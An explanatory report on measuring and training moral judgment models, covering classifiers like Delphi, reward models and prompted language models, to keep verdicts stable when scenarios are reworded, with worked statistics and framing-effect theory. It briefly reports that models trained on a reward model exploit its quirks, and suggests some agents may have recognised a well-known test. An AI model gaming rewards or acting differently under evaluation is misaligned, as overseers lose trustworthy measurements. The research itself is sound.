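# Training moral judgment models to give the same verdict when a scenario is reworded

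## What moral judgment models are and why wording matters to them

A moral judgment model is a machine-learning system that takes a written description of what someone did, or text written by another AI system, and returns a moral verdict or score. Researchers build these models to predict human moral opinion, detect hateful text and steer the training of other models. A known weakness is that the verdict can change when the same events are described in different words. One remedy is to reword each scenario many times, usually with a language model, and train the moral judgment model to treat all the versions alike. This helps only if the rewordings describe the same events, and language models don't always preserve them.

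### Three kinds of judge

A classifier gives a text a label, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", from a short fixed list. Training uses texts that people have already labelled and adjusts the model until its labels match theirs.

The best-known moral classifier is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021 and which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, described at length. It belongs to an earlier generation of AI. Its base is T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, which the team trained first on common-sense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. The queries are short. Delphi labels "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong again. (Strictly, it is a little more than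 a classifier, since it also writes a short phrase such as "it's rude" beside the label.)

Most of the Norm Bank came from older datasets, which the team used templates to convert into a common question-and-answer format. The largest source was Social Chemistry, a corpus of rules of thumb about ordinary conduct. Roughly 1.2 million of the examples pair a situation with one of three labels: positive, negative, or "discretionary", meaning the choice is up to the individual. Another 478,000 are statements the model has to agree or disagree with, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The annotators were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. In this field, a moral classifier's reported accuracy usually measures how often it agrees with a pool of annotators like this one.

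Four years later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They report that Delphi matched 92.8% of the labels on Norm Bank examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both long since superseded. Two less prominent results are more relevant to wording.

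One example comes from a test for social bias. The team combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements of the form "poor people have the right to own property", and counted a failure whenever Delphi disagreed with one. Delphi failed on 1.3% of them. When the team added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", failures fell to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned what people aspire to. That seems plausible, since the original wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, while the new wording is clearly about how it ought to be. But then the drop is partly a correct response to a different question, and we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the drop has that cause and how much is a quirk of phrasing.

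The other result comes from a hybrid version of Delphi that used paraphrases when judging. GPT-3 rewrote each event several ways, and filters discarded rewrites that failed checks on length, on who did what to whom, or on mutual entailment (each sentence has to follow from the other). The system combined Delphi's verdicts on the remaining rewrites with its verdicts on parts of the event and with hand-written moral rules, then searched for the most coherent set. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a collection of morally charged queries on which Delphi did poorly, and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The paraphrases were one of several components, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the gain. Unlike the methods this report covers, the hybrid system did not change Delphi's weights.

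A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes reward models as networks that approximate human preferences in this way. The usual training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled with the one a person preferred. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) also describes training on individually scored responses. Although nobody asks a reward model outright whether something is wrong, its score implies a moral verdict wherever the annotators had moral reasons for their preference, for instance when they preferred a refusal to instructions for hurting someone. Its mistakes also have wider effects than a classifier's, because developers train other models to raise its score. Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way will exploit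 any quirk in the reward model.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose system that receives the scenario together with instructions on how to judge it. It needs no training data for this particular task. Its ability comes from the vast general text it learned from and from whatever its developer did afterwards to shape its behavior. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Each model had to return one of five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information) and a paragraph of explanation. The verdicts often changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold a post from another point of view.

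Researchers still use the older datasets even though newer judges exist. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), evaluations of language models' morality typically rely on static benchmarks such as Delphi and ETHICS. ETHICS is one of the collections that went into the Norm Bank.

### How a verdict becomes attached to wording

Each scenario in a classifier's training data typically appears once, in the words its writer chose, with one label. Writers often use disapproving words for acts they disapprove of, so wording is correlated with moral content. Suppose that nearly every text containing "behind his back" is labeled "wrong". A model that detects the deception and a model that merely reacts to the phrase would get the same training examples right. Training rewards correct labels, so those examples would not favor either model.

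The second model has learned what is usually called a shortcut, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), citing others, defines as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a wide range of failures have the same source: ordinary training scores each answer by itself, so it never specifies how the answers to two related inputs should relate. They concede that a sufficiently expressive model trained on broad enough data may become consistent anyway. They argue against waiting for this because developers have already used most of the easily available text, and the inconsistencies persist.

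The presence of a cue in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for reliance, mostly on a task unrelated to morals in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a standard dataset for this task, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To find out whether a model uses such cues, they had a language model remove each cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label fell. For BERT, an older text classifier, confidence fell for nine of the ten cues they reported. For RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same data, it fell for six, and removing the contradiction cues that affected BERT did not lower it. When the task was judging whether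 reviews were positive or negative, the method found no exploited cues. Data with only one wording per scenario therefore make shortcuts possible, but each model has to be tested to find out which ones it uses.

Reward models seem especially vulnerable to changes in wording. Human comparisons are expensive, so the training sets are usually small, and Wu and colleagues expect small sets to encourage overfitting to style. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) name length and formatting as features that reward models wrongly treat as signs of quality. Ravuru and Srivastava also found suspicious correlations with surface patterns in preference data, but they did not test whether any reward model used those patterns.

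The early evidence on moral verdicts themselves again comes from Delphi. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave it standard psychological questionnaires and found it so sensitive to phrasing that they wrote ten prompts for many of the items and averaged the results. Delphi disagreed both with the claim that following a society's traditions is never wrong and with the claim that following them *may* be wrong, although one of the two must be true.

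A second case from the same paper is harder to interpret. Delphi judged it acceptable to pull a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers onto one, but unacceptable to push a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the more violent wording of "push him", compared with "pull the switch", may explain the difference. That is possible, but the acts also differ, and people too find the pushing less acceptable. One description of each act is not enough to tell whether the act or the wording changed the verdict. Separating the two requires keeping the act fixed while varying the words, which is the basic idea behind training on rewordings.

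Delphi's developers had already tried a mild form of this. To make the model more robust to differences in form, they added versions of their examples with altered inflections, punctuation and capital letters, and turned some statements into questions. These changes rarely affect the meaning, but they also barely affect word choice, such as whether a sentence uses "snooped" or "read".

### The diary example

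The following scenario is invented: "Maya read her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself." Here are five ways a language model might rewrite it.

- (a) "Because she feared her brother would hurt himself, Maya read his diary."
- (b) "Maya went through her brother's private diary, worried about his safety."
- (c) "Her brother's diary was read because of a fear that he would hurt himself."
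- (d) "Maya snooped in her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself."
- (e) "Maya read her brother's diary."

All five are rewordings, which may or may not preserve meaning. A paraphrase, in the strict sense used here, is a rewording that keeps everything that bears on the verdict. Swapping the clauses, as in (a), gives a paraphrase on almost any view. Dropping the motive, as in (e), does not, because Maya's fear is the main thing that might excuse her. Delphi's verdicts on killing bears show how much a verdict can depend on motive.

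The three in between are open to argument. Version (b) adds the word "private" and replaces a fear of self-harm with a general worry. Version (c) omits who did the reading, and a sister may have a standing that a stranger lacks. Version (d) describes the same act with a verb that implies some disapproval. Human judges respond to such differences too, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* lists emotional salience and the closeness of the people involved among the features that shift what people will permit.

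Suppose a model excuses Maya in the original scenario but condemns her when the clauses are swapped. This is nuisance variation, a change in the verdict caused by features of the wording that should not affect it. Invariance would rule this out, because it means giving the same output for every input in a set that someone has declared equivalent. The choice of set matters, since a model can be perfectly invariant over a badly chosen one. A model that answers "wrong" to everything is also invariant, whatever the set.

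So a good judge also needs sensitivity, which means changing its output when a morally relevant fact changes, as it perhaps should when Maya's motive is removed. Srivastava and colleagues train reward models on both demands at once. In some training pairs, the responses differ in a quality that matters, and one is labeled the winner. In others, the responses differ only in ways that should not count, and the pair is labeled a tie.

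Two training methods use rewordings. Both start with a paraphraser, a system that writes the rewordings but is not guaranteed to preserve the original's meaning. Paraphrase augmentation adds the rewordings to the training data and gives each one the original's label. If annotators called Maya's act acceptable, the model trains on six texts labeled "acceptable" instead of one. Consistency regularization needs no labels for the rewordings. It adds a penalty during training whenever the model's outputs for the original and a rewording differ, but it doesn't specify which answer they should agree on.

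A careless pipeline would use a language model to generate five rewordings of the diary sentence and treat them all as equivalent. If a rewording only swaps the clauses, augmentation and regularization both work as intended. If it leaves out the motive, augmentation teaches the model that reading a brother's diary for no stated reason is acceptable, and regularization teaches it that the reason makes no difference. The model then shows over-invariance, which means giving the same verdict for inputs that deserve different ones. Verdicts would change less often between rewordings in both cases, so over-invariance would look like progress by that measure.

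The count can also mislead before any training. If two versions of a scenario "might legitimately be read differently", as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) puts it, then different verdicts on them are not evidence of failure, and training the model to give the same verdict may remove a distinction it had drawn correctly. The central question about this approach is therefore whether training removes only the effects of incidental wording or also teaches the model to ignore moral differences that an imperfect paraphraser introduced.

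## Measuring how much verdicts change with wording

Before training a judge on rewordings, a developer needs to know how much its verdicts depend on wording. The developer can reword a set of scenarios, run the judge on both versions and count the changed verdicts. For a prompted language model, this count overstates the effect of wording, because the model usually picks its words with some randomness and can change its verdict even when the text is the same.

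Some models change their answers to identical prompts much more often than others. In tests for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two Claude models repeated their answers to identical moral questions 97.5% and 98.8% of the time after a gap of weeks, while a third model, Luna, did so only 85.6% of the time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models what to deal with first in scenes such as a girl playing in ankle-deep water beside a submerged camera. Each model answered all 285 prompts four times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same side all four times on 92% of the prompts, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 Flash switched at least once on more than a third of them.

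A trained classifier or reward model normally returns the same output for the same text, so any change in verdict comes from the change in text.

### Subtracting the noise floor

For a model that does vary, the remedy is to judge each original several times, judge each rewording several times, and ask whether verdicts differ more between wordings than between repeats of one wording. The flip rate is the share of scenarios whose verdict changes between two wordings:

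$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i\neq v'_i]$$

$N$ is the number of scenarios, $v_i$ is the verdict on the original text of scenario $i$, $v'_i$ is the verdict on the reworded text, and the bracket is 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. The same formula gives the noise floor when $v'_i$ is replaced by a second verdict on the original text.

Suppose a model judges 100 scenarios "acceptable" or "wrong". On 76 of them, its verdict never varies. On another 4, it always gives one verdict for the original and the opposite verdict for the rewording. The remaining 20 are borderline, and the model is equally likely to give either verdict each time, whatever the wording. Comparing one pass over the originals with one pass over the rewordings will show about 14 flips, from the 4 scenarios that rewording reverses and half of the borderline ones, for a flip rate of 14%. But two passes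 over the originals alone would show about 10 flips, so the noise floor is 10% and wording accounts for only 4 points.

The subtraction is this clean only if the floor covers both wordings. Say the model calls a scenario acceptable with probability $p$ in the original wording and $q$ in the new one. One run on each wording gives different verdicts with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs on the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs on the rewording with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtract the average of the two same-wording rates from the flip rate, and what remains is

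$$(p-q)^2$$

A rewording that moves the model from 50% to 60% acceptance adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, so flip rates are a poor way to detect modest shifts. Running each wording many times and comparing $p$ with $q$ directly works better. A floor measured only on the originals can also hide a large effect. If the model is undecided about the original ($p=0.5$) and certain about the rewording ($q=1$), half the pairs flip, but repeat runs on the original also disagree half the time, so the comparison shows no effect of wording.

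"Flip rate" has no standard definition. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), it refers to answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when a majority vote across paraphrases replaces the answer to the original wording. The same paper uses "non-determinism rate" for the share of questions on which at least two paraphrases get different answers. Adding paraphrases can raise this rate but cannot lower it.

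With many paraphrases per scenario, a more stable summary is paraphrastic consistency. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, define it as the probability that a model is either right on both of two phrasings of a problem or wrong on both. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

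$$P_C=E[\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2]=1-2E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

where $E$ is the average over problems. When there are only two possible verdicts, being right twice or wrong twice amounts to giving the same verdict twice. The measure therefore also works for moral scenarios with no agreed answer, with $\theta$ as the share of paraphrases that the model calls acceptable. If it excuses Maya in four of five paraphrases of the diary story, $\theta$ is 0.8 and the consistency for that story is $0.64+0.04=0.68$.

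Models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, $P_C$. A model that is right 80% of the time has a $P_C$ of 1 if it gets the same 80% of problems right however they are phrased, and 0.68 if its errors are spread evenly across the paraphrases of every problem. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of everyday reasoning problems and found that consistency rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning. Random variation lowers $P_C$ too, so $P_C$ needs the same comparison with repeats of identical text.

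Normalized entropy describes how widely a model's verdicts on a single text are spread:

$$NE=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

$K$ is the number of possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of runs that return verdict $k$. The result is 0 if every run returns the same verdict and 1 if all verdicts are equally common. With five possible verdicts and fifteen runs, the result is about 0.15 if fourteen runs return one verdict and one returns another, and about 0.31 if the split is twelve to three.

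### Scoring free-text answers

These formulas need a verdict from a fixed list. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) proposed an early score that needs neither a fixed list nor correct answers. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, then collected answers from 11 models. For each answer, a language model wrote the rule of thumb that the answer seemed to follow. Software turned the answers and rules into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The score is 1 when the texts for a question are identical and falls as they spread apart. It equals 1 minus the product of the average distance and the entropy of the texts' shares of the total distance.

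No model scored above 0.681, and Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. That score is hard to interpret because texts lose points for different wording even when they mean the same thing. In an earlier version, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), they also scored the paraphrased *questions*, which they had selected for having the same meaning, and got 0.860. (The two versions differ on whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 scored 0.681.) The correlation between the scores and human judgments of whether two answers meant the same was 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules of thumb.

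The work's more lasting contribution was a control that varied temperature, the setting that governs randomness. At higher temperatures, repeated answers to the same question became less consistent, but consistency across paraphrases hardly changed, so randomness alone could not explain the inconsistency across paraphrases.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, instead translated answers into logical statements and checked them for contradictions. They found contradiction rates of up to 78% in three small models. But their questions about a scenario differed in the moral tension they raised as well as in style, so some of the contradictions may have arisen because the questions asked different things.

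### The Reddit study

The largest measurement of moral verdicts is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study from March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11 altered versions of each of the 2,939 posts, and four older models made 129,156 judgments of these versions. Each model also judged every original three times.

Three of the alterations were surface edits: removing a background sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Two changed the point of view, retelling the post either as a first-person dilemma without Reddit vocabulary or as a story about "the main person". The other six added or changed a line to shift the blame in one direction. Separately, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the protocol, meaning how they asked for a verdict. The table's first column of figures gives the percentage of posts on which three runs on the same text did not all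 give the same verdict. The other columns give the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Model | Identical text | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
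| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Surface edits probably changed a few verdicts in a hundred, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits have little effect beyond noise. They reason that the 7.5% flip rate lies within the models' self-disagreement of 4 to 13%, but the two rates are not directly comparable. A post counts towards self-disagreement if *any* of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip is a single run that departs from the most common verdict on the original. Three runs have more chances to disagree, so with two possible verdicts the three-run rate is 1.5 to 3 times the chance that one fresh run departs from the usual verdict. The 8.3% self-disagreement rate therefore corresponds to a single-run rate of roughly 3 to 5.5% (somewhat more if several verdicts are in play), which is below the flip rate. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate exceeds self-disagreement even without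 this correction.

These edits add, remove or replace details and leave nearly all of the original wording alone, so they are also not strict paraphrases. The 7.5% is therefore weak evidence of how much verdicts change when someone tells the same story in other words.

The point-of-view versions come closer to rewording, and they changed 24.3% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 37.9% of the dilemmas were stable under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. These figures don't show whether a change in point of view *should* change a verdict. They are also hard to interpret because the models received different instructions and answer labels with the new versions. Models chose among Reddit's acronyms for an original post, but among labels such as "Main_At_Fault" for the third-person version. The original posts were already in the first person, so the main changes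 in the first-person version were the loss of Reddit vocabulary, a new closing question and the new labels. Even so, 21.3% of verdicts flipped, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so a good part of the effect may come from the new instructions.

Changing only the protocol had effects of similar size. When the models were asked to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate field that precedes the user's text, changed 22.5%. When the models received the post without instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. Only 35.7% of the combinations of model and text got the same verdict under all three alternative protocols.

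Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call protocol the dominant factor, which seems too strong. The protocol tests used a smaller sample with equal numbers from four verdict categories, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts are by far the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. For posts where no one was at fault, the paper gives two figures, 30.2% and 54.0%. The protocol sample therefore contained a larger share of verdicts that flip easily. Also, a language model inferred the verdicts from free text when answers were given without instructions. It agreed with human annotators only about half the time, so part of the 55% is probably labeling error.

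GPT-4.1's verdict entropy averaged 0.043 over fifteen runs per post, which means that nearly all posts got a unanimous verdict, while DeepSeek V3's averaged 0.157. Verdicts on posts with higher entropy were more likely to flip after an edit, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 when entropy and the reference verdict came from separate runs.

In one such post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. Three of the four models first said that no one was at fault. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", a line meant to help the narrator, three of the four blamed the narrator. It is debatable whether this is an error, since a person's attitude to what they did can count as evidence. For the same reason, the 10.8% flip rate for edits meant to shift blame does not measure nuisance variation.

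### Closer paraphrases

Studies with stricter paraphrases have found smaller effects, though on less data. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models in April 2026, each with its reasoning mode off ("instant") and on ("thinking"). Ten of the 100 scenarios appeared in two phrasings. In both modes, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both phrasings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were each consistent on all ten pairs in instant mode and on nine in thinking mode.

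Madur declares the hypothesis of paraphrase brittleness "rejected", but ten pairs are too few to support that. The confidence intervals extend about 20 points in each direction, and a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of all pairs would still show no changes in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. Each verdict was also the majority of three runs, which removes some of the noise that a single run would show. On identical text, the verdict varied between runs for at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. The Reddit study had a similar result for thinking. Turning it on raised the share of cases in which Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under three structured protocols only from 67.8% to 69.2%.

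*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which studies clinical decisions in which values conflict, has a better design. A language model split each case into a neutral scaffold and the phrases that express a value, and the researchers reworded one phrase at a time and kept the rest fixed. They reran the identical text as a baseline, and reversed the value as a control to check that the models respond when the meaning changes. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average flip rates were below 9% for reworded text and 3% for identical text. A statistical test did not distinguish the two, though a real effect of a few points remains possible.

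Li and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning that a model writes before it chooses, rather than the scenario. When they neutralized claims such as "human safety takes priority" in the reasoning of three Qwen models, the models put the person or animal first roughly 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Paraphrases that kept the meaning did not have this effect. But flips in opposite directions can cancel out in overall rates, so the lack of effect is stronger evidence against a systematic bias than against instability in single cases.

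### Rewording an agent's situation

By contrast, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (September 2026) reported a much more alarming result in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They tested what models *do* as agents, systems that act through software tools. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In the second, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent decides whether to answer a question about data policy directly or just send a link. They wrote five full versions of each scenario, crossed them with five levels of severity, and ran each of nine models 100 times on every combination.

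At one level of severity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in question 99 percentage points more often in one version of a scenario than in another. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs per version and a true rate of 50%, the gap between the highest and lowest rates among five identical versions would average about 12 points.

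Their stability score builds the noise correction in. At each severity level $j$ they compute the variance of the action rate across the five versions, subtract the variance that 100 random runs would produce anyway, and call the remainder $\sigma^2_j$ (or zero, if it is negative). Then

$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\sigma^2_j}{0.30}}$$

where 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. A model that always acts in two versions and never in the other three scores 0. Llama 3.3 scored 0.59 on the data policy scenario, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 points between versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.76 on the upgrade scenario corresponds to about 13. These figures are less dramatic than 99 but still far above noise.

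### Why the results disagree

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of statistic. The 99 points are the largest gap among many comparisons, while the 7.5% for surface edits is an average over thousands of posts. The result for the single worst Reddit post would look alarming too. But the standard deviations behind the stability scores are large even though they aren't worst cases, so the contrast must have other causes as well.

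The amount of rewritten text is probably one factor in how much verdicts change. In a supplementary test, Libert and colleagues reworded parts of a published scenario in which an agent can trade on inside information. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. Changing the name of the stock, the tools, the manager or the AI system gave values of 0.11 to 0.16, while changing the wording and sentence structure gave more than 0.53. The surface edits to Reddit posts belong at the low end of that scale.

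Which part of the text changes may matter as much. A full rewrite of an agent scenario changes the agent's instructions along with the events, and evidence from outside ethics suggests that rewording instructions lowers agreement by itself. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers language models that grade other text, rewording the prompt lowered agreement more than repeat runs did, by 0.181 on average for coherence ratings and by about 0.05 for factuality and for preferences between answers. Training a judge on reworded scenarios under one fixed set of instructions would leave this source of instability in place.

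The scenarios also differ in difficulty. Libert and colleagues built theirs so that both options are defensible, and most models chose each option about half the time on the data policy question. In most Reddit posts, the models find one person clearly at fault. Many of Madur's scenarios are textbook dilemmas that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data. In the insider-trading test, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade under any wording, either because they firmly reject insider trading or because they recognized a well-known test.

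Libert and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, so another possibility is that a version changed something that matters, such as how urgent the leak sounds. A cleaner experiment would take one set of checked scenarios, reword the events and the instructions separately, and repeat every condition.

All of these figures come from prompted language models, and they do not carry over to a trained classifier or reward model, which has no random noise but may rely more on surface cues. Developers need to measure their own judge, preferably with the same rewordings they will later train on. The repeat runs are worth doing even if the average effect is small, because they identify scenarios on which the model has no consistent verdict. Training for agreement on those scenarios would push the model toward one verdict without any evidence that it is right.

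## Deciding which rewordings should leave the verdict unchanged

To train on rewordings, a developer needs sets of texts that the model must treat alike. Choosing those sets is a moral decision, even though it can look like routine data preparation, because it determines which features of a story may not affect the verdict. A developer who pairs the diary sentence with the version that omits Maya's fear is training the model to treat her motive as irrelevant, even if no one intended that.

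Pres and colleagues describe such rules as a link between two relations, where inputs that stand in relation $R$ must have outputs that stand in relation $S$. For paraphrases, $R$ is "these mean the same" and $S$ is "these answers are equivalent". They suggest that a purpose-built checker or a language model can decide when $R$ holds. They anticipate the objection that this only moves the difficulty into choosing the rules, and reply that recognizing an inconsistency is much easier than writing consistent answers from scratch. This reply is convincing for many factual questions but weaker for moral ones, because deciding that two stories are morally equivalent requires a view about what matters morally, which is what the judge is supposed to be learning.

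Test designers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the irrelevant material themselves. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that adds morally irrelevant information to a case and checks whether a model still picks out the same relevant features. Across eight models, the additions often changed how many features a model listed but changed the content of the lists little. Rewording is harder to control than adding information because it replaces words already in the story.

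### Three kinds of rewording

| Change | Diary example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Maya read her brother's diary becuase she feared he would hurt himself. | Same |
| Clause order | Because she feared her brother would hurt himself, Maya read his diary. | Same |
| Close synonyms | Maya read her brother's journal because she was afraid he would hurt himself. | Same |
| Motive | Maya read her brother's diary because she wanted to embarrass him. | Free to change |
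| Consent | With his permission, Maya read her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself. | Free to change |
| Knowledge | Maya read her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself, although his doctor had just told her he was in no danger. | Free to change |
| Who acted | A neighbor read Maya's brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself. | Free to change |
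| Passive voice | Her brother's diary was read by Maya because she feared he would hurt himself. | Disputed |
| First person | I read my brother's diary because I feared he would hurt himself. | Disputed |
| Evaluative words | Maya snooped in her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself. | Disputed |

Changes to spelling, clause order or close synonyms should not affect the verdict because they give no new reason for or against the action being judged. A misspelling may reveal something about the writer's schooling, and the model should ignore misspellings partly so that its verdict doesn't depend on that schooling.

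People usually cite motive, consent, knowledge and the identity of the actor when they excuse or condemn someone. Training must allow the verdict to change when one of these changes, so each changed version needs its own label. The verdict won't always be different. For example, a judge who already excuses Maya will also excuse her if her brother gave permission.

The passive sentence in the table names Maya, unlike the earlier passive version, which isn't a disputed case. First-person narration keeps the facts but changes who vouches for them. When Maya tells the story, the only evidence of her fear is her own word, and she has a reason to claim it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose point-of-view rewrites changed about a quarter of verdicts, similarly suggest that models treat perspective as a cue to the social context.

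### The argument for ignoring disputed wording

The case for putting disputed rewordings in the invariance set runs as follows:

1. A verdict on an act should depend only on the act and its circumstances: what the person did, why, to whom and with what knowledge.
2. Two descriptions that are true of exactly the same events report the same act in the same circumstances.
3. "Maya read the diary" and "The diary was read by Maya" are true of exactly the same events.
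4. So both deserve the same verdict, and training may remove any difference.

In decision theory, a version of this principle called description invariance holds that equivalent descriptions must lead to the same decision. According to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, it is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it.

Premise 3 is safe for the passive. It is doubtful for "snooped", which suggests secrecy as well as disapproval, so treating that word as nuisance requires the further assumption that it conveys only the narrator's attitude. Invariance also has a practical argument in its favor that doesn't depend on equivalence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise an equity concern about verdicts that depend on how skilfully people present themselves. If Maya loses a favorable verdict because of the word "snooped", a narrator who knows to write "read"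 gains an unfair advantage.

### What a choice of words reveals

The main objection comes from research on framing effects, in which people respond differently to descriptions that seem equivalent, such as "75% lean" and "25% fat" for the same ground beef. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that psychologists were wrong to use logical equivalence as their standard, which requires only that each description be true whenever the other is. They argued that different responses are irrational only if the descriptions are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

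Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, explain why the distinction is easy to miss. If A and B are logically equivalent, anything that follows from A also follows from B. But a listener knows only that *the speaker said* A, which is not equivalent to the speaker having said B. The premises in the argument above are about events, while a moral judge receives a text that somebody chose to write.

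The rest is elementary probability. Let $C$ be some relevant background fact, and suppose a speaker chooses between wordings A and B. If the speaker is more likely to say A when $C$ is true, then hearing A makes $C$ more probable than hearing B does:

$$P(\text{"A"}\mid C)>P(\text{"A"}\mid \text{not } C)\;\Rightarrow\;P(C\mid \text{"A"})>P(C\mid \text{"B"})$$

Suppose that 30% of people who read a sibling's diary are merely prying, and that narrators write "snooped" for about 60% of those people and 10% of the others, and "read" for the rest. Out of 100 cases, "snooped" appears in 25, 18 of which involve prying, and "read" appears in 75, 12 of which involve prying. The probability of prying is 72% after "snooped" and 16% after "read", so a careful reader should take the verb into account.

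Experiments show that speakers do choose their words in this informative way. In one, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% reported the number of black rolls if the die had only one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tend to mention whatever exceeds expectations. In another experiment, participants described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to give its success rate instead of its failure rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read it was incompetent, although both teams had the same rates. Listeners notice such choices. When asked for "a half-empty cup", participants more often handed over one that had started out full.

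Leakage alone does not justify a changed verdict. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) list the choice between active and passive voice among the places where leakage occurs, but they also require that whatever leads speakers to choose a wording justify the listener's reaction. A narrator may use the passive because the story is about the diary, which has no bearing on whether Maya did wrong. "Snooped" meets the requirement more easily, because what would lead a narrator to choose it, such as Maya's habit of prying, also counts against her.

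There may not always be one right verdict to preserve. A person may value both privacy and protection without having decided which comes first. If one wording brings privacy to mind and another brings protection, that person can give two different verdicts without making a mistake. Training a model to give the same verdict for both wordings would then settle a conflict that the labelers had left open.

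The objection also matters for training data. McKenzie and colleagues point out that wording carries no information when an experimenter assigns it at random. Much the same is true when a paraphraser swaps "read" for "snooped" without knowing anything more about Maya. A judge trained on such data will learn to ignore the verb. Human narrators don't choose their verbs at random, so ignoring the verb may be a mistake when the judge reads their stories.

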